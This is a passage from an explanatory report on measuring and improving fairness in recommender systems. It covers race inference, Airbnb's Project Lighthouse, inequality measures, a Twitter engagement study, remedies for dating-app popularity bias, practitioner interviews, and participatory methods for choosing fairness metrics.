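Software can also estimate each person's race. One common American method starts with the races that people with the same surname reported in the census, then adjusts for the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. Other software estimates race from photos. The team then labels each person with their most likely group and calculates the metric as usual.

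Even fairly accurate labels can hide much of a gap between groups. Suppose an app has 900 white members who each appear in 100 lists a week and 100 Black members who each appear in 60. Software that infers race labels 90 per cent of each group correctly.

| Label | White members | Black members | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White" | 810 | 10 | 99.5 |
| "Black" | 90 | 90 | 80 |

The ratio appears to be 0.80 instead of 0.60, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Half of the people with the label "Black" are white, because 10 per cent of a large group is as many people as 90 per cent of a small one. If the mistakes have nothing to do with exposure, the shrinkage follows a formula:

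measured gap = true gap × (Black share of those labelled "Black" − Black share of those labelled "white")

Here the measured gap is 40 × (0.50 − 0.01), or about 20 lists a week. A team that knows the two shares, perhaps from a smaller group of members who stated their race, can divide the measured gap by the difference between the shares to recover the true gap.

The correction fails if labeling mistakes depend on exposure. Suppose the ten Black members labeled "white" are lighter-skinned and appear in 100 lists a week, like white members. The other 90 must then average about 56 lists. The same correction now gives a gap of 46 instead of 40.

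Ghosh and colleagues warn that such software may be less accurate for some groups, and that careless use of its labels can make unfairness worse. In the example, if the app promoted everyone labelled "Black", half of the people it helped would be white. They also object on ethical grounds to inferring people's sensitive traits without their consent. That objection is stronger for an app that stores the label and uses it in its rankings than for one that uses it once to calculate an average.

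### Perceived race on Airbnb

Airbnb doesn't ask American guests for their race. Since 2020 it has run Project Lighthouse, a measurement programme it developed with civil-rights and privacy organisations. A third party records the race it perceives from a user's first name and photo, and Airbnb compares outcomes across the groups.

Perceived race is arguably a better measure here than self-reported race, because a prejudiced host reacts to what the name and photo suggest. The same is true of daters who judge a photo. Perceived race is a poorer measure when the goal concerns people's own identity, such as whether a music service gives enough exposure to Indigenous artists. Reviewers can also disagree about the race of the person in a photo, and hosts may perceive that person differently than reviewers do.

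Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports how often guests got a confirmed booking after clicking "Reserve". In 2021 the rate was 94.1 per cent for guests whom reviewers perceived as white and 91.4 per cent for those they perceived as Black. By 2023 the rates were 96.2 and 94.8 per cent, so the gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

The improvement looks smaller if we compare failed bookings. In 2021, guests perceived as Black failed to get a booking 46 per cent more often than guests perceived as white, and in 2023 they failed 37 per cent more often. Booking became easier for everyone, which accounts for much of the narrowing of the gap in percentage points.

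Airbnb partly credits its own changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval and making pending requests more prominent to hosts. But it doesn't compare guests who got the changes with guests who didn't, so the figures can't show how much each change helped. The figures also leave out anyone who expected a refusal and never clicked "Reserve".

But the programme did help Airbnb find a cause it could address without treating anyone differently by race. Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and that guests without reviews were less likely to get a booking. It then made it easier for the booking guest's travel companions to receive reviews too.

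### Keeping labels apart from accounts

A company can reduce the risk to privacy by learning only group-level figures. Airbnb reports in *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* (2024) that it analyses trends in aggregate and doesn't associate perceived race with specific people or accounts. In a typical arrangement, one party holds the demographic labels and another holds the outcomes, and they release an average only if the group is large enough that nobody can work out an individual's data. The results may then leave out small groups, including the combinations of attributes that a team may most need to check.

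Another technique, randomised response, adds mistakes on purpose. A member enters their race on their phone, which has a 10 per cent chance of reversing the answer before sending it. The company receives the same labels as in the earlier table, so it can't be sure of anyone's race. Because it chose the error rate and the mistakes are unrelated to exposure, it can still recover the true gap with the same formula. But it would need roughly two and a half times as many members to estimate the gap as accurately as with true labels.

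Neither arrangement clearly takes a company outside the GDPR. A published average may be anonymous, but someone had to process individual data to produce it. Airbnb's method may also be difficult to use in Europe under the new exception in the AI Act, because Airbnb relies on an outside reviewer and the exception doesn't allow other parties to access the sensitive data.

### Inequality across all providers

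Some measures avoid the problem by ignoring groups. The Gini coefficient is based on the difference between every pair of providers:

Gini = sum over all pairs of |difference in exposure| ÷ (2 × number of providers × total exposure)

Each pair counts twice, once in each order. A simpler measure is the share of all exposure that goes to the top 1 per cent of providers. A team can calculate either measure from its own logs alone, and can reject any new version of its software that makes the figure worse. Ghosh and colleagues report that LinkedIn has reduced bias by avoiding versions that increased overall inequality in experiments.

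Overall inequality can fall without the gaps between groups getting smaller. The table adapts an example from Ghosh and colleagues, with six people in two groups.

| Change | Exposure in group A | Exposure in group B | Gini | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 50 | 0.25 | 26.7 |
| The first and last people swap | 50, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Better-off members give some to others in their group | 20, 20, 20 | 45, 50, 45 | 0.21 | 26.7 |

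The swap removes the group gap but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, while the transfers within groups do the opposite.

Reducing inequality between individuals can even create a gap between groups. Suppose the members of group A have exposures of 10, 10 and 80, and those of group B have 30, 30 and 40, so the group averages are equal. If the platform takes 40 from the person with 80 and divides it equally between the two people with 30, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.37 to 0.27, but group B now has more than twice as much exposure as group A. Something similar could happen on a music service if most of the plays for one group of artists went to a few stars.

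These measures also change little when a small group is disadvantaged. Suppose that in the app with 900 white and 100 Black members, every white member gets the same exposure and every Black member gets 40 per cent less. The Gini coefficient is then only 0.04. On a real platform, where exposure varies far more between individuals, such a gap would be hard to notice in the overall figure.

### The Twitter study

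Ghosh and colleagues tested whether inequality and group gaps move together in practice. They used Twitter accounts that other researchers had matched to American voter records, which gave the users' gender, race, age and political affiliation. They kept people who had tweeted at least once in every month of 2021, leaving 174,600 users and 269 million tweets. They counted the likes and retweets each user received each day.

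They then calculated the Gini coefficient and the top 1 per cent's share for every day of the year, along with two measures of group disparity. One is the average distance of the groups' averages from their common mean. The other considers only the extremes:

worst-case gap = 1 − (lowest group average ÷ highest group average)

Finally, they checked whether days with more inequality also tended to have larger group gaps. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the days in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

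The correlation between overall inequality and the average distance reached 0.61 for groups defined by one attribute and 0.78 for groups defined by two, such as race and gender. The worst-case gap was more weakly related to inequality. For political affiliation alone, the correlation was low and not statistically significant.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that inequality measures can be a useful proxy for average group gaps when a platform has no demographic data. They warn that their results are correlations and do not show that reducing inequality would reduce group gaps. The days they compared differed because people tweeted and liked different things, not because Twitter had changed its algorithm to make engagement more equal.

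Part of the relationship may also come from how the measures are calculated. The average distance is measured in likes and retweets, so it tends to grow on busy days even if every group keeps the same share. If busy days are also more unequal, perhaps because a few tweets go viral, inequality and the average distance will rise together. The worst-case gap is a ratio, so it doesn't have this problem, and its correlation with inequality was weaker. One viral tweet can also raise both inequality and the average of its author's group, especially if the group is small. Dividing people by two attributes makes groups smaller, which might help to explain why the correlations were higher for those groups.

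The study measured likes and retweets because the number of times people saw each tweet was not public. Ghosh and colleagues see an advantage in this, since a platform can't make engagement look more equal just by showing people tweets they don't want. But engagement also depends on what readers like and how many followers an author has, so the results are weaker evidence of how Twitter's software distributed attention. They also cover only fairly active American users, and Asian users were significantly under-represented.

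A team could use an inequality measure for routine monitoring and occasionally compare it with the racial disparity in a sample where race is known or perceived. If the two stop moving together, the inequality measure no longer works as a proxy on that platform.

### Remedies for popularity bias on dating apps

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze could correct popularity bias without knowing anyone's ethnicity. Breeze would not have to believe that unpopular people deserve protection as a group. If the app exaggerates popularity, and dark-skinned members are less popular on average, removing the exaggeration would also remove the part of the racial gap caused by it.

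Adjusting for how often people had seen each profile would close only part of the gap. In the earlier example of an app that ranked people by their past Likes, Black members' exposure fell to 0.52 of white members'. The adjustment would raise that ratio to 0.72, which matches the ratio of the rates at which viewers Liked the two groups. To raise it further, the app would have to give some people more exposure than their popularity warrants.

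An app without demographic data can favour profiles that get few matches. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an algorithm by Xia and colleagues that gives priority to users with a low estimated chance of a match. This helps a disadvantaged group only to the extent that its members are among the least matched. Suppose Black members appear in 72 lists a week on average and white members in 100, and the app gives 50 extra appearances to each of its 200 least-matched members. If 30 of those are Black and 170 are white, the ratio of Black to white members' average appearances rises from 0.72 to 0.80, but most of the extra appearances go to white members because there are more of them.

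Another proposal, by Pizzato and Silvestrini, is to make every recommendation mutual, so that if the app shows Anna to Ben, it also shows Ben to Anna. A member who receives ten recommendations a day then also appears in ten other people's lists. For an app like Breeze, which shows only a handful of profiles a day, this could come close to demographic parity among equally active members without any data on race.

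This rule has limits too. On an app for straight people with 700 men and 300 women, showing each woman ten men a day means showing each man only about four women. Members who have given up on the app may receive fewer recommendations and so appear less often. Like any rule that only equalises exposure, the rule could still separate members by race or leave a gap in Likes.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that research has yet to show how well mutual recommendations work for less popular users. They add that most methods for reducing popularity bias come from services that recommend things such as films or news, and that no one has yet shown how these methods affect discrimination in dating. The arithmetic above shows how exposure might change, but not whether dark-skinned members would get more dates.

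They see some benefit in having to work without ethnicity data, because a company that measures a gap may improve the number without reducing the harm. But without measuring the gap, a company can't tell whether its remedy worked. An app could introduce mutual recommendations in randomly chosen cities and ask a sample of members there and elsewhere about their ethnicity. It could then compare exposure and dates, and check how often members of different groups saw each other.

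## How teams choose a fairness goal, and whom they ask

At large technology companies, the engineers who build a recommender often work out for themselves what fairness should mean. Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 machine-learning practitioners in 2022, at seven companies that each serve more than a billion customers a year. All 11 said their duties included assessing and improving fairness, but none spent more than a tenth of their time on it.

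### Fairness work with and without rules

The practitioners' fairness work fell into two categories. In the first, a law or company rule set the goal, such as the ban on racial discrimination in job recommendations. The second covered everything else, including race in dating recommendations and the popularity of a creator's content. The practitioners found the second category harder, but even when the law set the goal, they had no standard tools for reaching it.

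A project usually starts with the legal team, which tells the engineers what data they may not use. The engineers then guess where unfairness might arise and write metrics to check, relying more on experience than on published research. They test the model on past data and release it to some users. This often reveals problems nobody expected, because past data can't show how people will respond to new recommendations. The engineers then write more metrics, and in a typical project they end up with more than five new ones.

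A metric written for one product may suit it better than one from a research paper. But a team that writes metrics after results start to arrive risks finding unfairness where there is none. If each of five independent metrics has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a fair system has a 23 per cent chance of triggering at least one. A team that stops as soon as its numbers look good may instead miss real unfairness.

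Teams reuse little of this work in later projects. About half of the practitioners had trouble reusing their companies' older metrics because they could find the code but not the reasons behind it. Teams then start each project almost from scratch, and two products at the same company can end up with different standards even though no one decided they should differ.

Managers gave fairness little weight when judging a project's results, so most practitioners were neutral about spending more time on it. The figure for engineers in general may be even lower than a tenth, since people who agree to an interview about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues.

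### Why engineers found lawyers clearer

Every practitioner's company had a team of fairness specialists, but the engineers found the lawyers easier to work with. The lawyers joined at the start of a project, gave a plain yes or no, and explained the risk. The fairness specialists usually arrived after the model was in use. They sometimes commented on an outdated design, used terms the engineers didn't know, or raised problems that the engineers agreed with but couldn't fix.

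Most engineers could decide whether to act on the specialists' advice. One said the team would normally remove a single piece of data on request, but anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. This favours small changes, regardless of whether they help.

Yan and colleagues recommend bringing the specialists in earlier and agreeing on a shared vocabulary. Both would help, but part of the contrast comes from the different questions the two teams answer. A lawyer can say that a dating app may not use race as an input. That instruction is easy to follow, but it doesn't settle how much exposure Black members should get. A fairness team can't give an equally clear answer until the company has chosen a goal. Yan and colleagues also heard only from the technical side, and the specialists might describe these projects differently.

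### A decision tree for choosing a metric

Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023), in *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems*, tried to make the choice of metric more orderly. They collected 24 papers that each introduced a fairness metric for recommendation or ranking, sorted the metrics into categories, and arranged the categories as a decision tree. They interviewed 15 Spotify employees who were using the tree, and revised it along the way. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), describes the study in more detail.

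Each employee chose a recommender they knew and described a harm it might cause. For a harm to groups of providers, they then answered these questions in order:

1. Does the possible unfairness affect providers or users?
2. Does it affect individuals or groups?
3. Does the team want to check one group or compare two or more?
4. Is the group missing from the recommendations, or does it appear too low in the list?
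5. Which property should the system have? For example, should a group get a set share of the top places, or should its ranking match its relevance?

The last answer leads to a category of metrics. The route is shorter for users and individual providers because fewer papers cover them.

The employees had trouble at every step. One worried about stereotypes of different countries and couldn't decide whether to focus on providers or users, since a stereotype can harm both the artists it describes and the listeners who see it. Another wanted to check whether lesser-known artists got a fair place in the lists. Comparing their exposure with a target and comparing it with another group's exposure both seemed reasonable. Four employees said the fourth question was the hardest, partly because they didn't know the technical terms.

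Four employees called the choice between individual and group fairness one of the easiest, yet all four picked the option that fitted their problem less well. One of them chose individual fairness despite wanting to compare providers from different countries, which is a question about groups. Such confident mistakes are more worrying than the hesitation elsewhere, because people who feel sure of an answer don't ask for help. At the last step, one employee chose the path that mentioned "utility" because a product manager would accept that word more readily.

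Some of the difficulty came from the tree itself, because people had to choose one branch where two might apply. Smith, who was an intern at Spotify during the study, worked from notes instead of recordings, so the details of what people said are less certain.

Suppose a dating team uses the tree because its app ranks Black members low. The first question is awkward because every member is both a provider and a user. The team can answer the next three easily because it wants to compare groups that appear too low in the list. It then has to choose between a set share of the top places and a ranking that matches relevance. That choice depends on whether users' racial preferences may determine exposure, and the tree doesn't help the team decide that. The team would do better to settle the goal in words first and use the tree only to find metrics that match.

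Smith concludes that there is often no single correct approach, and that teams need more help weighing trade-offs than finding formulas. The employees were uncomfortable making these choices alone. Some thought product managers should set the goal and engineers should handle measurement. One had previously worked somewhere that left the whole decision to individual engineers.

### What companies allow

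Smith also interviewed 21 experts on fairness or recommender systems, 11 from industry and 10 from universities, about how companies evaluate fairness. Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, present the same study as a paper. The experts described three constraints:

- **Competing interests:** the team that owns the model wants to release it quickly, and may tell the fairness team to come back in three to six months.
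- **Lack of power and access:** a senior manager often sets the goal, and the evaluators may have no demographic data. They may also be unable to consult users, because the company fears bad publicity if it asks them about an unreleased product.
- **The need for approval:** managers prefer metrics that are simple to explain and don't threaten revenue.

People adapt as best they can. Some wait for complaints on social media, so they act only after somebody has been harmed. One company keeps test accounts for invented people, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, to see what the system recommends to them. Another has a list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics but can't test them all for every feature. Smith calls adapting in this way "pragmatic fairness" and defends it as better than doing nothing. That seems right, provided the team remembers what it left out. Test accounts, for example, don't show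 whether a real nurse in Bangladesh would find the recommendations useful.

Three of the experts said that their teams make the system as fair as they can without letting some business measure fall by more than a fixed amount, rather than setting a required level of fairness. That amount can matter as much as the choice of metric. In the earlier example of six dating profiles, giving the two groups equal exposure reduced Likes by about 4 per cent. If managers accept a loss of only 1 per cent, the app can raise group B's exposure from 0.60 of group A's to about 0.75 at most. Whoever sets the limit also decides how fairly the app can treat group B, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about fairness.

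A company could instead set a fixed standard of fairness and improve its business measure as far as that standard allows. Smith sees this as closer to the ideal but rare in practice. It suits hiring better than dating, because arguing that closing a racial gap would reduce recruiters' clicks would traditionally be a weak legal defence.

### What creators and daters asked for

The people whom a system ranks may notice harms that its builders don't. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four online focus groups with six content creators and seven dating app users. Without being given a definition of fairness, the participants described their own experiences, wrote goals for a platform they all knew, and then designed metrics, specifying the data needed and the score that would count as fair.

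Creators complained mostly of too little exposure. They thought platforms favoured accounts with large followings, and that posts disappeared or lost their audience without explanation. Daters' main complaint was being shown to the wrong people. Two daters who had excluded men from their preferences still received Likes from men, and a South Asian man got a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences.

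Creators and daters both said they wanted equal exposure, but they meant different things by it. Several creators wanted exposure to depend on the quality of the work, not on who had made it. Daters wanted an equal chance to be seen, but several wanted it only among the people they hoped to meet.

One creator proposed comparing the average exposure of different demographic groups and calling the platform fair if the averages were within 5 per cent of each other. Before anyone can apply this rule, it has to specify whether 5 per cent means percentage points or a proportion of the higher average. If posts by one group reach 20 per cent of their potential audience and posts by another reach 16 per cent, the gap is 4 percentage points, which would pass, but it is also a fifth of the higher figure, which would fail.

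A dater proposed that an app should show each profile to at least 50 to 60 per cent of the people its owner wants to reach. This would not prevent the problem the daters had described. Suppose a woman has excluded men on an app where 1,000 women want to meet women. If the app shows her profile to 600 of those women and 2,000 men, it meets this target, although 77 per cent of the people who see her profile are men. A team would need both this metric and another participant's, which would detect the problem because it counts how many profiles the app shows to people who have ruled them out.

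These metrics are rough because they came from ten minutes of brainstorming. The complaints behind them are more useful because a team can turn them into better metrics.

### When participants want opposite things

Some participants wanted incompatible things. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which she saw as theft from artists like her. Another member of the same group made art with AI and thought a ban would be unfair to him. No exposure metric can settle their disagreement, which was about whether AI art deserves an audience.

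Daters faced a conflict between diversity and safety. Some wanted apps to reduce discrimination by showing a wider range of profiles, including those of less conventionally attractive people. But they also worried that this would expose trans users and others to abuse from people who didn't want to see them. One participant suggested that an app should follow the preferences users state but not infer others from their past swipes. This suggestion, which resembles the earlier compromise on race in dating, would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because a hostile user may state no preference.

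The participants also distrusted metrics in general. Two found the pass marks hard to choose, and one called them arbitrary. The same dater feared that developers would stop caring once they reached the pass mark. Another pointed out that an app could meet its target for a marginalised group by being so unpleasant that hardly anyone in the group stayed. A team can guard against this by reporting how many members of each group have left, alongside the score of those who remain.

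The study's small sample limits what a team can conclude from it. Nine of the 13 participants were women, and all but one described themselves as white, some along with another identity. All seven daters were in their twenties. None was Black, so the focus groups can't show what Black daters want from an app, which is what a company like Breeze would most need to know.

### Negotiating a metric with EARN

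In the focus groups, nobody had to reach an agreement. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, tested a procedure that requires one. Its four steps give it its name:

1. **Explain:** each person uses software that illustrates eight fairness metrics with charts and individual cases.
2. **Ask:** the person ranks their three favourite metrics, says how much unfairness they would tolerate, and gives reasons.
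3. **Review:** a team goes through the definitions together.
4. **Negotiate:** the team agrees on a metric or defines a new one.

The researchers tried this with 18 people who had no background in AI. The model in the scenario predicted whether a person's credit was good or bad, so the study covered yes-or-no decisions, not ranked lists. The researchers split people with similar preferences across teams so that each team would have something to negotiate.

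Seven people chose conditional demographic parity as their favourite metric, which here compares groups such as men and women with the same kind of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's rating to stay the same if only their gender, age or foreign-worker status changes. Five chose consistency, which requires similar people to get the same rating. Two people had joint favourites, so the numbers overlap. Nobody put ordinary demographic parity first, although researchers use it more than any other metric.

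Participants also disagreed about how much unfairness to accept. The largest gap between groups that they would tolerate ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged about 9. Luo and colleagues describe these limits as stricter than the law expects, citing a ratio of 0.8 as the threshold in US law. Watkins and Chen show why this ratio, known as the four-fifths rule, is not a legal threshold. A gap also isn't comparable with a ratio. A gap of 9 points gives a ratio of 0.90 if the two groups' rates are 90 and 81 per cent, but 0.55 if they are 20 and 11 per cent.

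The three teams negotiated in different ways but ended up with similar results:

| Team | How it negotiated | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used majority votes until it split three to three, then discussed reasons | Conditional parity first; counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
| 2 | Heard everyone's reasons, but nobody changed their mind; required unanimity | Conditional parity first; then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
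| 3 | Held a debate that two members dominated | Counterfactual fairness first; then conditional parity |

This shows that people without technical training can discuss metrics sensibly and reach a compromise within an hour. It is weaker evidence that they can make hard choices. The researchers asked for a result that everyone approved, which encouraged the teams to add metrics instead of choosing between them. Adding metrics also had no consequences for the participants, since they didn't have to run a bank on the result. They had to agree on metrics, but not on how large a gap to allow.

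Some of the favourite metrics also have weaknesses that matter more in other domains. One participant noticed that age can affect credit history, so comparing people with the same history may hide unfairness to the young. The study's counterfactual test changes only the recorded attribute. Breeze's algorithm has no record of ethnicity to change, so it would pass even if it showed dark-skinned members far less often.

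All 18 participants played the role of people judged by a credit model. A hiring platform would also have to include recruiters and employers, who pay for the service and know more about it. If two confident people could dominate a group of equals, a recruiter could easily dominate a group of job-seekers. The platform could let each side agree on a position before they meet.

### How much weight to give the people consulted

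The best argument for consulting people is that they know things the team doesn't. Engineers trying to give everyone more exposure would probably not have guessed that daters wanted fewer views from the wrong people. Participation may also make the result more legitimate, because people who lose exposure have more reason to accept the outcome if they had a say. This is plausible, but neither the focus groups nor the EARN study tested it.

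Small groups can reveal a problem but not how common it is, and they can easily miss it. If one dater in 20 receives racist messages, a random group of seven has a 70 per cent chance of including none of them. A team should therefore use interviews to find possible problems, then surveys or its own records to measure how common they are. It should also look for people who have left the platform, since they may have had the worst experiences.

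Participants also tend to judge a system by how well it treats them. Smith reports that creators often felt unfairly treated when they got fewer views than they wanted. No ranking can satisfy everyone who feels this way. A team can get more useful answers by asking people to judge invented cases in which they have nothing to gain, and by asking for reasons as well as preferences. The team still has to decide between good reasons that conflict, as musicians and Kiva's staff found.

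Two of the experts Smith interviewed suggested citizen panels. A company would choose ordinary people at random, let them question specialists, and ask them to decide. For example, a panel could spend half a day choosing between two or three metrics. OpenAI and Meta have funded such panels on other questions. Smith warns that companies tend to limit panels to narrow choices, so the members can't question the process or ask whether the system should exist.

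Random selection has another weakness when the question concerns a minority. On an app with 900 white and 100 Black members, a random panel of 12 has a 28 per cent chance of including no Black members. When it includes some, the others can usually outvote them. A dating company that wants to know whether its ranking is fair to Black members should recruit enough of them to be heard, and shouldn't decide the question by majority vote. Hiring law gives candidates some rights that no panel of recruiters can vote away. Where the law sets no rule, a minority's only protection may be the way the company designs the consultation.

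A company can also ignore what participants tell it, because none of the participatory methods described here is binding. It can make its consultation more credible by announcing in advance which decisions the panel will control and by publishing its reasons whenever it rejects the panel's advice. The company could still break these commitments, but outsiders would be able to tell.

### What to write down

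A written record would address several of these problems. The next engineer would know why a metric exists, the fairness team would have a goal to apply, and people who lose exposure would have something specific to challenge. Yan and colleagues recommend that companies document their metrics and past fairness work. Smith adds that teams should justify their choices openly and admit that every correction helps some people and disadvantages others. The table shows what a record could contain, with invented entries for two systems.

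| Entry | Job recommender | Dating recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title VII protects candidates from racial discrimination | No clear US federal rule for a race-blind ranking; Dutch equal-treatment law applies in the Netherlands |
| Attribute and reason | Race, because of a long record of exclusion from jobs | Race, because the ranking may magnify users' preferences |
| Goal in words | Equally able candidates get equal exposure | The app doesn't assume a racial preference that a user hasn't shown |
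| Who may lose | Candidates whom recruiters' past clicks have favoured | Members whom the app now shows to almost every new user |
| Metric | Exposure by race among candidates whom reviewers rated equally able | Racial mix of the profiles shown to new users, compared with a random selection |
| Pass mark and its source | Ratio of at least 0.95 over a month; smaller gaps could be chance | Within 2 percentage points; a provisional guess |
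| Business limit | None | Up to 3 per cent fewer Likes |
| People consulted | Candidates, recruiters, employers | Members of each group, including some who have left |
| Options rejected, and why | Equal exposure regardless of ability, because employers need qualified staff | Exposure in proportion to Likes, because it would count users' preferences twice |
| Known weakness | The reviewers may be prejudiced too | It doesn't cover long-standing members |
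| Owner and review date | Head of search; every six months | Head of matching; after each major change to the model |

The record should include the team's answers to the checklist for reusing a metric, if the metric came from another domain. The team should also note in the record where the data on race come from and how reliable they are.

Writing down the goal and the pass mark before measuring keeps the team from choosing a standard that the system already meets. An arbitrary pass mark does less harm if the team records that it is a guess and when they will review it.

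For the entry on weaknesses, one expert in Smith's study suggested writing down, in plain English and from the point of view of someone affected, what a rise or fall in the metric would mean. The team can then ask how the metric could improve without progress toward the goal. In the dating example, the app could show each new user a perfectly mixed first page and return to its old ranking on the second. A team that notices this in advance can measure the later pages too.

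Lawyers may object to keeping such a record because a claimant could use it to show that the company knew about a gap. That risk is real, but the Dutch decision on Meta suggests that ignorance isn't a safe defence either. A record that also includes a reasoned decision and a date for the next check probably looks better in court than one that shows only the gap.

A private record helps the company's staff but does little for legitimacy, because nobody else can check it. The company can publish part of it, including the goal, who may lose out and the pass mark, without revealing how its ranking works.
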